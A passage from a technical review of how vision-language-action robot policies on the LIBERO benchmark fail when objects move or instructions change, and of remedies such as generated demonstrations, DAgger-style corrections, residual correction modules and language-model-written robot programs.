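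The method also needs a correct reward in every maze the adversary chooses. The *CoinRun* follow-up tried to remove this requirement. Its agent kept learning on levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no reward information. It went back for the coin in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck.

Behavior cloning has no reward from which to calculate regret. An adversary could look for scenes in which several candidate policies disagree, as de Haan and colleagues did, but a person would have to demonstrate the right action in each of them. Fang and colleagues instead change the policy's output while the robot is running. They predict each action twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerate the difference:

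action = without + 1.5 × (with − without)

Suppose π0.5 would move the gripper 10 millimeters to the right without an instruction and 2 millimeters to the right when asked for the left cup. The formula gives 10 + 1.5 × (2 − 10) = −2, so the gripper moves 2 millimeters to the left. When a separate network made the prediction without an instruction, success at requested tasks in simulation rose from 13.2 to 21.7 percent, and completion of the original task fell from 60.9 to 36.2 percent. The drop was nearly three times the gain, so the robot often abandoned the original task without completing the requested one.

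Extra demonstrations helped more. Fang and colleagues trained the robot on 20 demonstrations of each familiar task, then tested four rarely demonstrated tasks on the real arm. Without the correction formula, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the rare tasks, 8 with one of each, and 22 with two of each. The second demonstration raised success at putting a cup in a basket from 2 to 8 trials out of 10, but the number of times the robot picked up the right-hand cup fell from three to two.

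## Do current robot models still reach for where the object used to be?

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles household objects. Developers of vision-language-action models usually report success rates on four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the robot always moves a black bowl to a plate, but the bowl starts in a different place in each task. In the Object suite, it puts a different grocery item in a basket in each task. The Goal suite has different tasks in a single scene, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. An attempt succeeds if the objects end up as the instruction requires. Many models now succeed in more than 95 percent of attempts.

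### Test scenes that nearly repeat the training scenes

These scores are less impressive than they look, because LIBERO tests a model on the tasks it trained on. *LIBERO-PRO* explains that each test keeps the instruction, objects, background and success condition of a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice in the images. The benchmark therefore keeps objects nearly where they were in training, much as a fixture held parts in place for a playback robot.

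Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026), in *MINERVA*, measured how large a policy must be to do well on such a test. They trained small networks from scratch on 1,693 demonstrations. The networks could not read instructions and instead received a number identifying one of the 40 tasks. A network with 0.99 million parameters succeeded in 96.75 percent of 2,000 attempts, and one about half that size succeeded in 95.05 percent. π0.5, with about four billion parameters, reached 97.5 percent in a separate evaluation of 400 attempts. The gaps mean little, since changing only the random seed in training moved the 0.99-million-parameter model's score between 94.6 and 96.75 percent.

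Sendai and colleagues then changed the task numbers without retraining the network. When they gave each task the number of another task in its suite, success fell to 6.5 percent. When they gave every task the number of its suite's first task, about one attempt in ten succeeded on three of the suites, as expected if the robot always did the first task. An instruction on LIBERO therefore mainly selects one of 40 known tasks. The Object suite was the exception, with 22 to 36 percent of attempts succeeding despite the wrong number, probably because its scenes look different enough to identify the task.

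The small policy had memorized its 40 tasks, but it still relied on its cameras to perform them rather than replaying 40 stored motions. When Sendai and colleagues shrank the part of the network that processes images and enlarged the rest to compensate, success on the Long suite fell by 4.6 points.

### What happened when the object moved

*LIBERO-PRO* tested the robot models π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA. Models that had scored above 90 percent on the ordinary test nearly always failed when the objects were in new positions. On the Goal suite, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, while π0.5 succeeded in 38 percent of attempts.

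The researchers also increased the displacement step by step. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position. π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units, but not beyond that.

A policy can have a wider range, like π0.5's, without locating the object correctly. Suppose a gripper can still grasp an object when its aim is off by up to 20 millimeters. A policy that always reaches for the usual place tolerates a displacement of 20 millimeters. A policy that gives equal weight to the usual place and the object's actual position is off by half the displacement, so it tolerates 40 millimeters. Both curves would fall to zero, the second at twice the displacement of the first.

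In some of the runs *LIBERO-PRO* describes, the gripper headed for the object's usual place. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. The paper attributes such failures to rote memorization of motions and layouts, but it gives these runs as examples and doesn't report how often each failure occurred.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. For changes to the layout, they tested adding objects to the table separately from moving the target. The performance of five models, including π0, dropped only slightly when objects were added but much more when the target moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that these models had learned where the target usually was instead of how to recognize it.

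Other changes in the study left the objects where they were. π0's success rate fell from 94.2 percent to 6.6 percent when the arm started in a different pose, and to 15.8 percent when the external camera moved. A policy that competently headed for the object's usual place would have succeeded from the new starting pose, since the object was still there, so π0 must have had some other problem. It may have repeated the demonstrated movements from the wrong starting point, or been unable to control the arm from an unfamiliar pose.

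### Do the models read the instruction?

In *LIBERO-PRO*, researchers replaced the instruction to fetch the salad dressing with "xxx", and the robot moved almost exactly as before. Fei and colleagues gave a blank instruction to OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with improved training for robot control. Its success rate hardly changed on the Object suite but fell substantially on the Long suite.

These tests are weaker evidence than they seem. If the scene already shows which task to do, the robot doesn't need the instruction, and "xxx" has no correct response, so ignoring it isn't a mistake. A better test is to request a different object in the same scene. When Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell nearly to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

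Still, these models do use language at least sometimes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, added competing text to the instructions of seven models. Even in the mildest version of the test, OpenVLA-OFT and one other model almost never succeeded, while the other five kept roughly 60 to 73 percent of their usual success. The extra text couldn't have made OpenVLA-OFT fail if the model ignored its instructions altogether. Apparently, it can do a familiar task without an instruction but still fail when given a confusing one.

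### An irrelevant object in the wrong place

Moving the target changes both the policy's input and the correct action, so a failure can have many causes. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, An, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by keeping the target, instruction, camera and arm fixed and moving only one object irrelevant to the task. They placed it in each cell of a 14-by-14 grid covering the workspace.

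Across two benchmarks, five models failed in 15 to 58 percent of attempts. The failures clustered in regions that An and colleagues call positional blind spots. Fei and colleagues had found several models almost unaffected by extra objects, but an average over a limited set of placements can easily miss such regions.

An irrelevant object can also block the arm or hide the target from a camera. The blind spots were in considerably different places for different models, which suggests that obstruction isn't the whole explanation. This isn't conclusive, because the models may take different routes to the target.

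An and colleagues then collected new demonstrations with the irrelevant object inside the blind spots and trained each model further on them. Failures fell by 40 to 85 percent. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the failure rate fell from 31 to 16 percent after one round and to 8 percent after a second, but a third round didn't lower it further. The new demonstrations showed the same task with the same target, so they mainly added evidence that the other object's position doesn't matter.

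### Seventeen policies on eight tasks

The largest of these comparisons is *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), by a team that includes some of the *LIBERO-PRO* researchers. It tests 17 policies on eight LIBERO tasks, two from each suite. The researchers made 22 kinds of change before the robot started ("static shifts") and 20 while it was working. They reviewed videos of every changed task in six rounds to check that the robot could still complete it.

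When nothing was changed, the policies succeeded in 63.8 to 98.5 percent of attempts. Their average success rates were 33.9 to 71.2 percent under static shifts and 35.3 to 81.8 percent under changes during the run. These averages combine very different conditions, from a new table texture to an obstacle in the arm's path, so the results for a moved target bear more directly on whether the policies still reach for the object's old position.

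| Success rate (%), averaged over the four suites | No change | Target moved before the start | Target moved during the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.8 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 36.2 | 5.4 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 60.4 | 52.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 64.2 | 21.7 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 72.5 | 49.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 73.3 | 50.4 |

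FastWAM, LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy are world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The others are vision-language-action models. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 do about equally well on the ordinary tasks, but π0.5 succeeds twice as often as OpenVLA-OFT when the target has moved before the start and nine times as often when the target moves during the approach.

Absolute success rates from different studies are hard to compare. π0's rate on the unchanged tasks is 63.8 percent here but 94.2 percent in Fei and colleagues' study, which covers all 40 tasks and may have used a different trained version.

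When the target was moved before the start, 16 of the 17 policies did better on the Spatial suite than on the Object suite, often by a wide margin. Anchor-Align, a model trained for robustness, succeeded in 95 percent of attempts with a moved bowl but in only 1.7 percent with a moved grocery item. A likely reason is that the same bowl appears in many places in the Spatial demonstrations, whereas each grocery item has its own usual place. This would match the example of the cup and the jug, where demonstrations could reveal which object mattered only if the two moved independently. However, the researchers chose the size of each displacement separately for each task, so the moves in the Spatial suite may have been easier to handle.

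### Replaying a motion on purpose

In one experiment, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compares learned policies with playback. After something changed during a run, the robot stopped using its policy and replayed actions from a reference run in which nothing had changed. Replaying those actions lowered average success by 16.8 to 40.8 points for the five policies tested, compared with letting the policy continue.

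The average hides two opposite effects, which the results for π0.5 show clearly.

| Change during the run | Success with π0.5 in control (%) | Success with replay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Target moved during the approach | 50.4 | 0.0 |
| Carried object put down somewhere else | 65.3 | 0.0 |
| Camera moved | 16.3 | 98.8 |
| Images from one camera lost | 65.8 | 99.4 |

Replay failed whenever the object had moved from its recorded position, for the same reason that a recorded painting program misses a shifted bathtub. It was almost perfect when only the camera moved or failed, because it doesn't use the camera. The 24.1-point average loss for π0.5 therefore depends on how many changes of each kind the benchmark includes. A benchmark with more camera faults could have made replay look better than the policy.

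If π0.5 had only been repeating a memorized motion, its success rates should have resembled those in the right-hand column of the table. Instead, it found the moved target in half of the runs, which shows some ability to follow objects that playback robots lacked. It also failed in most runs when the camera was moved, a change that would not have affected a playback robot.

OpenVLA-OFT is closer to playback on the first of these tests, scoring 5.4 percent against zero for replay. Its other results are harder to interpret because its replays succeeded in only 48.8 percent of runs when a camera failed, even though a camera failure cannot affect a replay. Its loss of 40.8 points, the largest of the five, therefore partly reflects some other problem.

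### Live and frozen images

Another experiment tested whether the policies benefit from what the cameras show after a change. In the live condition, each policy received new images as usual. In the frozen condition, it kept receiving the last image from before the change for about an eighth of a normal run. Frozen images can cause failures even if nothing in the scene changes, so the researchers subtracted that effect:

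G = (live − frozen, with the change) − (live − frozen, without the change)

For OpenVLA-OFT and a target that moved during the approach, this gives

G = (5.4 − 0.0) − (97.1 − 45.6) = −46.1 points

Averaged over all 20 changes, G was negative for each of the five policies, from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT.

A policy with a negative G can still benefit from its cameras. In the example, live images raised success from zero to 5.4 percent after the target moved. G is negative only because they made a larger difference when nothing changed. A policy that succeeds in 5.4 percent of runs can lose at most 5.4 points when its images are frozen. In a more drastic test, Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black ones. Success fell almost to zero, which leaves little doubt that the models they examined depend on vision.

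Some individual results show a large benefit from new images. After the object π0.5 was carrying appeared elsewhere on the table, the policy succeeded in 65.3 percent of runs with live images and 19.4 percent with frozen ones (G was 40.7 points). The policy evidently used the new images to go back for the object.

New images could also hurt performance. When an obstacle appeared in the arm's path, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 9 percent of runs with live images and 50 percent with frozen ones. The live images of the obstacle must have changed the policy's actions, mostly for the worse. The demonstrations included no examples of a good response.

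### Looking more often

Action chunks offer a simpler explanation for reaching toward an object's old position. A robot that is still executing an old chunk can't respond to a change, as in the example of the nudged cup. If this were the main cause, success should rise steadily as the robot executes less of each chunk before it looks again.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested this with five policies and five kinds of change, including a moved target, an obstacle and a dropped object. Average success was 21.6 percent when the robot executed whole chunks of predicted actions, 24.1 percent when it executed half of each chunk, and 19.2 percent when it executed only an eighth. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy did better when they executed less of each chunk between observations, but Anchor-Align did better when it executed more. Late reactions therefore explain only a small part of the failures. A policy that responds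 badly to an unfamiliar scene gains little from earlier observations, and each new prediction is another chance to make an error.

Pausing the robot after the change seemed to help much more, raising average success by 18.9 to 28.1 percentage points for four of the five policies. But with the pause, π0.5 succeeded in at least 89 percent of runs for every type of change, even when the target or the camera had moved. Such uniform results suggest that conditions may have returned to normal during the pause, in which case the policy did not have to adapt.

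### Models that lose less, and what extra training adds

Some models handle changed scenes much better than the early results suggest. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the model ABot-M0 on LIBERO and tested it on the 10,030 changed scenes of *LIBERO-Plus* without further training. Its success rate fell only from 96.75 to 80.03 percent. With changed object layouts it was 79.08 percent, though this category includes scenes with extra objects as well as scenes with a moved target. A different starting pose for the arm remained the hardest change, at 60.77 percent.

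*Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites published *LIBERO-Plus* averages of 85.7 percent for π0.5 and 83.9 percent for another model, VLANeXt. VLANeXt's developers tried many designs and kept the one that scored best on *LIBERO-Plus*, so its score is weaker evidence of how the model handles changes that the benchmark doesn't include.

Higham and colleagues also describe a run in which π0.5 dropped a bowl after the camera angle had changed, picked it up again and put it on the plate. The benchmark counts this as an ordinary success. A robot replaying a motion would have continued to the plate with an empty gripper.

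Training on changed scenes can help, but unevenly. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained π0.5 further on a mix of 800 ordinary demonstrations and 800 covering five kinds of changes. It then tested the model on the eight evaluation tasks, for which the model had seen only ordinary demonstrations.

| Success rate (%) | π0.5 before | π0.5 after |
|---|---|---|
| Moved target | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| Moved destination | 71.0 | 73.2 |
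| Obstacle in the path | 19.8 | 96.3 |
| Moved camera | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| Changed arm position | 78.7 | 91.7 |

Each figure averages the results for a change made before the run and a similar change made during it. Overall success rose from 47.9 to 70.1 percent, but more than two-thirds of the gain came from tests with obstacles. This may be because a single behavior, such as lifting the object higher, could clear many different obstacles. When the target moves, the robot needs a different reach for each position, and moving the camera changes how positions in the image correspond to positions on the table.

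### Incapacity, wrong cue or wrong goal?

A success rate doesn't show where the gripper went. If a robot fails to pick up a moved object, the gripper may have closed at the old position, somewhere between the old and new positions, or right beside the object. In the last case, the policy would have followed the object but failed to grasp it. Most of the figures above don't distinguish between these cases.

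Some failures are best described as incapacity. Under new lighting, the MINERVA networks succeeded in at most 6.5 percent of attempts because they could no longer interpret the images, even though the objects were in their usual places and the task number was correct. π0's failures from a new arm pose may also be incapacity, unless it was repeating a motion. Obstacles are a borderline case, because the policy learned the missing skill after training on 800 new demonstrations. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization allows for a little extra tuning, but this was much more than a little. A robot that hits an obstacle on its way to the right plate also isn't pursuing a different goal.

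An and colleagues' experiment gives the strongest evidence for a wrong cue, because they changed only something that should have had no effect. The demonstrations that fixed most of the failures also kept the task the same. In the swap test by Zhang, Li and colleagues, most models reached for the requested object's old place, which supports the same conclusion for the target's position.

The runs in which the robot fetched soup instead of tomato sauce are the closest to an example of pursuing a wrong goal. The robot completed a coherent task that nobody had asked for, even though LIBERO's demonstrations include putting tomato sauce in a basket. But Fei and colleagues did not check whether the model could pick up the sauce in that scene, whereas Fang and colleagues ran such a check on π0.5 by removing the familiar object. The same failure can also be described as either following the wrong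 cue or pursuing the wrong goal, since a model that relies on the scene instead of the instruction will skillfully do whatever task usually goes with that scene.

Failures with removed objects are harder to classify. A robot that grasps at the air may be repeating a motion, heading for a familiar place, or producing the most common action because the image is unlike anything in its training data. *LIBERO-PRO* and its successor, *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, both report that models grasp at missing objects, move normally after nonsense instructions and reach for old positions. *LIBERO-PRO* took these failures as proof of rote memorization, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* says they do not by themselves establish memorization as the mechanism. Its own replay results support this caution, at least for π0.5.

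All of the LIBERO results come from simulation, and a real robot must also handle glare, slipping objects and imperfect calibration. When Fang and colleagues tested a real robot arm with three white cups, it usually chose the wrong cup but reached for that cup's current position.

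## Do the factory's remedies work for learned policies?

Factories dealt with changes in parts or surroundings by storing motions relative to the part, teaching the motions again, adding branches and checks to the program, or holding the part still. Developers now use a version of each remedy with learned policies, though not always at the same stage. For example, a factory controller applied the frame equation during production, but developers of learned policies often apply it beforehand to make training data.

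### Moving the demonstrations with the objects

MimicGen, a data-generation system from 2023, divides human demonstrations into segments that each concern one object. It moves each segment with its object into a new layout and checks the result in simulation. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) applied the same principle to all 130 of LIBERO's tasks, each of which has 50 demonstrations. In most attempts, its software places every object and fixture at random, within the limits of the table and the robot's reach. For every segment, it moves the recorded gripper poses with the equation a factory controller uses to follow a shifted part. It then joins the segments with interpolated movements, runs the whole motion in simulation and keeps it only if the task succeeds. This produced 132,610 training demonstrations.

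This method still requires choosing a frame, because each segment needs an object to follow, but many wrong choices fail in simulation. In Lozano-Perez's bracket example, if the insertion motion followed the bracket's place on the table, the robot would miss the pin and the software would discard that demonstration.

Random layouts separate an object from its usual place and neighbors, which no number of demonstrations with a fixed spacing between the cup and the jug could do. To help the policy use this variation, Singh and Kanjilal also gave it a list of detected objects and their positions, with a median position error below 3 millimeters.

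Singh and Kanjilal's policy had an average success rate of 0.72 across 20 tests in LIBERO-PRO. π0.5, the best published model, averaged 0.53 with more than ten times as many parameters. The gap was wider on the tests that rearrange objects or change the task, where Singh and Kanjilal's policy averaged 0.55 and π0.5 averaged 0.11. The overall averages understate this difference because many of the tests change only an object's appearance, the wording of the instruction or the table. OpenVLA averaged 0.52 overall without a single success in the tests that rearrange objects or change the task.

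Part of that gap may come from the testing procedure. Some test programs give the policy the old instruction but check whether it has achieved the new goal. When an independent tester supplied the new instruction, π0.5 scored 0.26 on the changed tasks instead of the leaderboard's 0.01. Singh and Kanjilal's policy scored 0.52 on these tasks, so it still leads, but by less than on the leaderboard.

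To test whether the policy used the positions it was given, the researchers left the camera images unchanged and gave each detected object the position of another. Success fell from 0.965 to 0.215 in the original layouts of the Object suite, where a memorized motion would have worked. Because only the supplied positions changed, the drop shows that the policy depends on them. The policy also has other ways to find an object. Without the list of detected objects and their positions, its success rate stayed at 0.965 in the original layouts and was 0.69 when objects had swapped places.

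A policy that follows supplied positions can fail the way a seam tracker does when it follows a scratch. If the detector confuses two objects, the arm will probably go to the wrong one, but an engineer can find the error by comparing the supplied positions with the objects on the table.

Singh and Kanjilal also moved the target object by 28 centimeters. When they moved it along one axis of the table, their policy succeeded in 86.5 percent of attempts and π0.5 in 10.5 percent. Along the other axis, the success rates were lower, at 49.5 and 7 percent, partly because the test files had moved the basket off the table in one of the ten tasks.

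All these results come from simulation and a single training seed. The simulator supplied the correct positions for training the detector, which recognizes only LIBERO's objects. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the new demonstrations and how much from the list of positions. The method also removes only the coincidences that somebody chose to vary. Singh and Kanjilal did not vary the objects' colors or textures. When the objects in the Long suite looked different, their policy succeeded in 45 percent of attempts, compared with 92 percent for π0.5.

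A developer can also tell the policy which object matters by naming it. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) split each command into a skill and an object. A pretrained model, kept fixed during training, finds the object in the image, and the policy receives the location separately from the skill. They trained a robot to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back, then asked it to rotate the banana. π0.5 performed almost perfectly on the trained pairs but could not reliably apply a skill to the other object, whereas the policy with separate inputs could. As with a coordinate frame, this depends on somebody naming the right object and the sensor finding it.

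### Training data that contradict the shortcut

*Perturbot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes three coincidences in ordinary demonstrations that don't depend on where objects are placed. The target fills the wrist camera's view because the operator is reaching for it, an object's name may always appear with the same verb, and a lift always follows when the gripper closes. A policy that learns the third coincidence makes the same mistake as the playback robot when a part is missing. When the researchers made the gripper close on nothing, π0.5 still lifted the gripper in 82 percent of trials.

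They changed the training data in three ways:

- Software inserted extra objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp, so the recorded action was still correct.
- A vision-language model wrote more detailed instructions that specified the object, its position and the operation.
- The researchers cut failed attempts and random movements into segments and labeled each with what the robot had actually done, such as moving the empty gripper to the left and opening it.

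On 50 real arrangements of objects that the policies had not seen, these changes together raised success from 42 to 84 percent. Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations raised it only to 48 percent. With the changes, the robot lifted an empty gripper in 24 percent of trials, down from 82, and an object near the wrist camera diverted it in 20 percent, down from 68. When it had grasped an object, it still lifted it in 92 percent of trials, so it had not become less likely to lift in general.

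Inserting objects into the images helped only if the demonstrated action remained correct. When the software put them anywhere in the image, including in the path of the grasp, success was 40 percent, slightly below the original policy's. With an object in that path, the demonstrator's motion appeared to pass through an obstacle, so it was no longer correct for that image. Removing the wrist camera reduced diversions to 12 percent but lowered overall success to 26 percent, because the robot also needed that camera to find and grasp objects.

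Liu and colleagues also tested whether a policy's success rate reveals such shortcuts. They made some changes to the input that should not affect the action, such as adding an irrelevant object, and others that should change it in a known way, such as naming a different target. A policy scored well only if it responded correctly to both kinds of change. Across 36 trained policies, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding shortcut failures on the robot, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary success rate.

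Relabeling cannot add an action that nobody recorded. If no demonstration shows the gripper reopening after missing an object, the policy has no example of how to try again.

### Re-teaching where the robot fails

A factory programmer corrected the points where the robot had gone wrong. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced, does something similar for a learned policy:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
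2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches. In early rounds, the expert may control some of the steps.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

The guarantee for DAgger treats the rounds as a sequence of prediction problems. Let ε_N be the average error that the best single policy could have achieved on the data from all N rounds. Ross and colleagues use a training procedure with "no regret", which means that its average error over the rounds exceeds ε_N by an amount that shrinks toward zero as N grows. If the average is that low, at least one of the N policies must have an error no higher than the average in the situations it reached itself. The linear bound then applies to that policy:

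extra cost ≤ uTε_N + a constant

T is again the number of steps, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT. With T = 100, u = 5 and ε_N = 0.001, the first term is 0.5, whereas the quadratic bound for behavior cloning with the same error rate is 10. But ε_N may be higher than the error on ordinary demonstrations, because the new situations can be harder to learn. The bound is of little use if no available policy can reproduce the expert's corrections.

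DAgger corrects drift because it supplies the recovery actions that a good demonstrator never needs. It can also expose a wrong cue if the policy's own behavior leads to situations where that cue and the right one disagree. The car that brakes only when its brake light is already on would soon reach a pedestrian with the light off, and the expert would label that moment "brake". In the tray example, however, the object would still be in the middle of the tray during every correction, so somebody would have to move the object.

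People find it hard to specify the correct action many times a second for an arm they are not controlling. In human-gated variants of DAgger, such as HG-DAgger (2019), the operator watches the robot, takes over when it is about to fail, and hands control back afterward. The corrections join the training set for the next round. This is easier for the operator, but the corrections cover only the errors the operator notices in time.

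Very few corrections may be enough for a narrow task. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 180 demonstrations to train a robot to insert cables into electric motors, then added five corrections totaling 16 seconds. For soldering, they added 14 corrections totaling 38 seconds. These covered unfamiliar motor positions and cases where the policy did not detect that the task was complete.

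Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues collected 242 recovery demonstrations for a packing robot at a Siemens factory, as they report in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026). Operators steered the robot into a failure and then showed how to recover. Zhu and colleagues warn that these failures may differ from the ones the policy gets into, and recommend letting the policy run until a person has to take over. The difference matters because DAgger's guarantee requires data from situations the policy itself reaches.

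### Correcting a large model without retraining it

Retraining a large model for each site is slow, so Guo and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train a small module that adds a correction to its actions. The module learns from an operator's takeovers, updating after each one while the operator keeps working. Its target is the operator's action, a_h, minus the large model's action, a_b. For example, if the model would move a plug 5 millimeters to the right and the operator moves it 2, the correction is −3 millimeters.

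The test used a real arm that had to push three kinds of plug into a power strip, with ten trials for each kind. After five hours of demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. With two hours of takeovers, the added module raised this to 16. Retraining π0.5 with HG-DAgger, using the same amount of human time, gave 6 successes, and a reinforcement-learning method gave 1. Thirty trials give only a rough estimate, but the module's advantage over HG-DAgger is too large to dismiss as chance. With the module, the robot still failed almost half the time, which is too often for a production line.

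Training also penalizes large corrections, which pulls the module's output toward zero in situations where nobody took over. This resembles re-teaching one point without changing the rest of the program. It has the same weakness, because a correction that compensates for a slipped clamp may be wrong once somebody repairs the clamp.

The module did badly when it received a_b as an input. Guo and colleagues explain this with a short proof. If Δ is the module's output, its error is

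Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h

The right-hand side is the error of an ordinary cloned policy that outputs a_b + Δ. Suppose the module takes a_b as an input and can represent any function of its inputs. Modules and cloned policies then correspond one-to-one, with the same loss, so training the module is the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch. A small network has to learn the whole action from a few takeovers, in the situations where the much larger model failed.

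A simulated test of a robot placing a soft thermal pad supports the practical advice. π0.5 alone succeeded in 57.5 percent of attempts. Adding the module raised this to 95 percent, but the rate fell to 40 percent when the module also received a_b. In many of the failures with a_b, the gripper hovered over the target and made small movements back and forth until time ran out.

Guo and colleagues call the problem causal confusion because the operator responds to the scene while the module depends on an action that the operator has overridden, but the name doesn't fit what they prove. If the model in the plug example had proposed 6 millimeters and the operator still wanted 2, the right correction would be −4 instead of −3, so the module should depend on the proposed action, a_b. The correction offsets the change in the proposal, and the robot moves the plug 2 millimeters in both cases. By contrast,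 a policy that has learned to wait for the brake light gives the wrong action when somebody changes the light. The theorem shows that the module loses the benefit of the large model, which is a problem mainly because the module has so little data.

Causal confusion can still occur during training. If the model proposed 5 millimeters in every takeover and the operator always wanted 2, the module might learn to subtract 3 from any proposal of 5, including a correct one. Guo and colleagues describe this danger, but their proof doesn't show that it happens.

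Removing a_b from the module's inputs doesn't eliminate the equivalence in principle either. The module still receives the camera images and the arm's state. If the instruction is fixed and the large model always gives the same action for the same images and state, a_b is a function of those remaining inputs, and the same proof applies. In practice, a small network can copy a_b from its input much more easily than it can reproduce the calculation of a model with billions of parameters. The theorem also leaves out the penalty on large corrections, which favors small changes to the large model's action. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

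### Programs written by language models

The robot languages of the 1970s let programmers write searches, branches and checks, but somebody had to write them for each job. Language models can now do much of this work. Singh and Kanjilal describe ASPIRE, a system in which a language model writes a program for each task, using tools that locate objects and plan motions. It debugs the program on practice layouts and stores successful repairs for later use. ASPIRE reportedly has a high success rate on LIBERO-PRO's tests with rearranged objects and changed tasks. On ten of these tasks, the two most successful language models needed about an hour and $12 to $18 per task. That is a small cost for a long production run, though it recurs with every new task.

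Earlier systems of this kind did less well. In the results listed in *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), CaP-X, another system that generates programs, averages about 18 percent on six groups of LIBERO-PRO tests, while the paper's own learned policy averages 32.5 percent. Xu, Zhu and colleagues first trained the policy's action-producing part on images alone, then added instructions, so that it would not learn from the start to ignore the language. Written programs therefore don't automatically beat a learned policy, and they have particular trouble with awkward grasps, tight placements and doors.

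*Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides control of the robot between a language-model agent and a vision-language-action model. The agent chooses among fixed commands, such as moving to a point, turning the wrist or opening the gripper, and briefly hands control to the model for grasping and other contact. The agent then receives new images and decides whether to continue or try again. In one run, the arm was already moving toward a basket when the agent detected that the gripper had failed to grasp a box of cream cheese. The agent moved the arm back, retried the grasp and then put the box in the basket.

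On LIBERO-PRO, the vision-language-action model succeeded in 50.0 percent of attempts alone and in 82.4 percent when the agent directed it. The agent first practiced each task on one layout and stored the commands that worked, describing objects instead of recording their coordinates. In the Goal suite, removing this stored experience lowered success from 87 to 79 percent when the instructions changed and from 87 to 31 percent when objects were swapped. A language model can choose the right object without practice, but it needs practice to learn how to approach the object and when to hand over control.

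One version of the system, Flash Mode, closely resembles a factory program with coordinate frames. It stores a successful sequence of commands, with positions defined relative to the objects. In a new scene, a vision-language model identifies the objects in the image, a depth camera supplies their positions, and the robot replays the sequence without further planning. Flash Mode succeeded in 581 of 800 attempts, or 72.6 percent. That rate is somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose each task's best stored sequence using the same cases they used for the final result. The method also requires a fixed order of steps and can make only the checks and retries that somebody planned beforehand.

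General-purpose language models can also direct the arm without a vision-language-action model. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, which described where the gripper should go next while ordinary software moved the arm there. When an operator took over, the software added the arm's positions at the start and end of the takeover to the model's next prompt. After two or three takeovers for the same kind of failure, that failure largely stopped.

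The tests included three LIBERO-Plus tasks with changed cameras and starting poses, chosen because π0.5 had done worst on them. On one, putting a mug into a microwave, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.8 percent of attempts without corrections and 99.6 percent with them. The paper's abstract gives 99.6 percent as the LIBERO-Plus result, although the experiment covered only a small part of the benchmark. In a different simulation, corrections raised the success rate for attaching a camera to a tripod from zero to 50 percent. Fine contact remains difficult because GPT-6 Astra is too slow to adjust a movement continuously.

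In these systems, the target object and the order of the steps appear in text an engineer can read, so a wrong goal is easier to detect and correct than in a policy that maps images directly to joint angles. A program can still send the arm to the wrong place if the camera misidentifies the object, and a check can still miss the error.

### Learned policies at a fixed workstation

Factories still hold much of the work in place when they introduce learned policies. Kim and colleagues, who work for the robot maker Neuromeka, automated a station where workers had inserted three cables into each motor and soldered them. The motors arrived in random positions, the cables bent differently each time, and each cable had only 0.3 to 0.6 millimeters of clearance in its hole. The robot used learned policies to grasp the motor, insert the cables and position the soldering iron. It did the rest with taught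 motions, in an order set by a conventional program. A seat held the motor during the work, and a holder presented the cables.

The developers also limited the policies' visual input. Software blacked out everything except the motor to be grasped, and for insertion and soldering it cropped the images to the area around the target hole. Like choosing a coordinate frame, this ruled out many wrong cues before training. When a force sensor under the seat detected a stuck cable, the robot pulled back a few millimeters and tried again.

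In 5 hours and 10 minutes on the production line, the robot completed 108 motors. It succeeded in 322 of 324 insertion-and-soldering operations, or 99.4 percent. In the two failures, the software classified a cable as fully inserted too early, and workers spent about 47 seconds repairing each one. The robot took 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for an experienced worker. The company measured this single run in its own factory, but the report describes every failure and the motors went through the usual quality tests.

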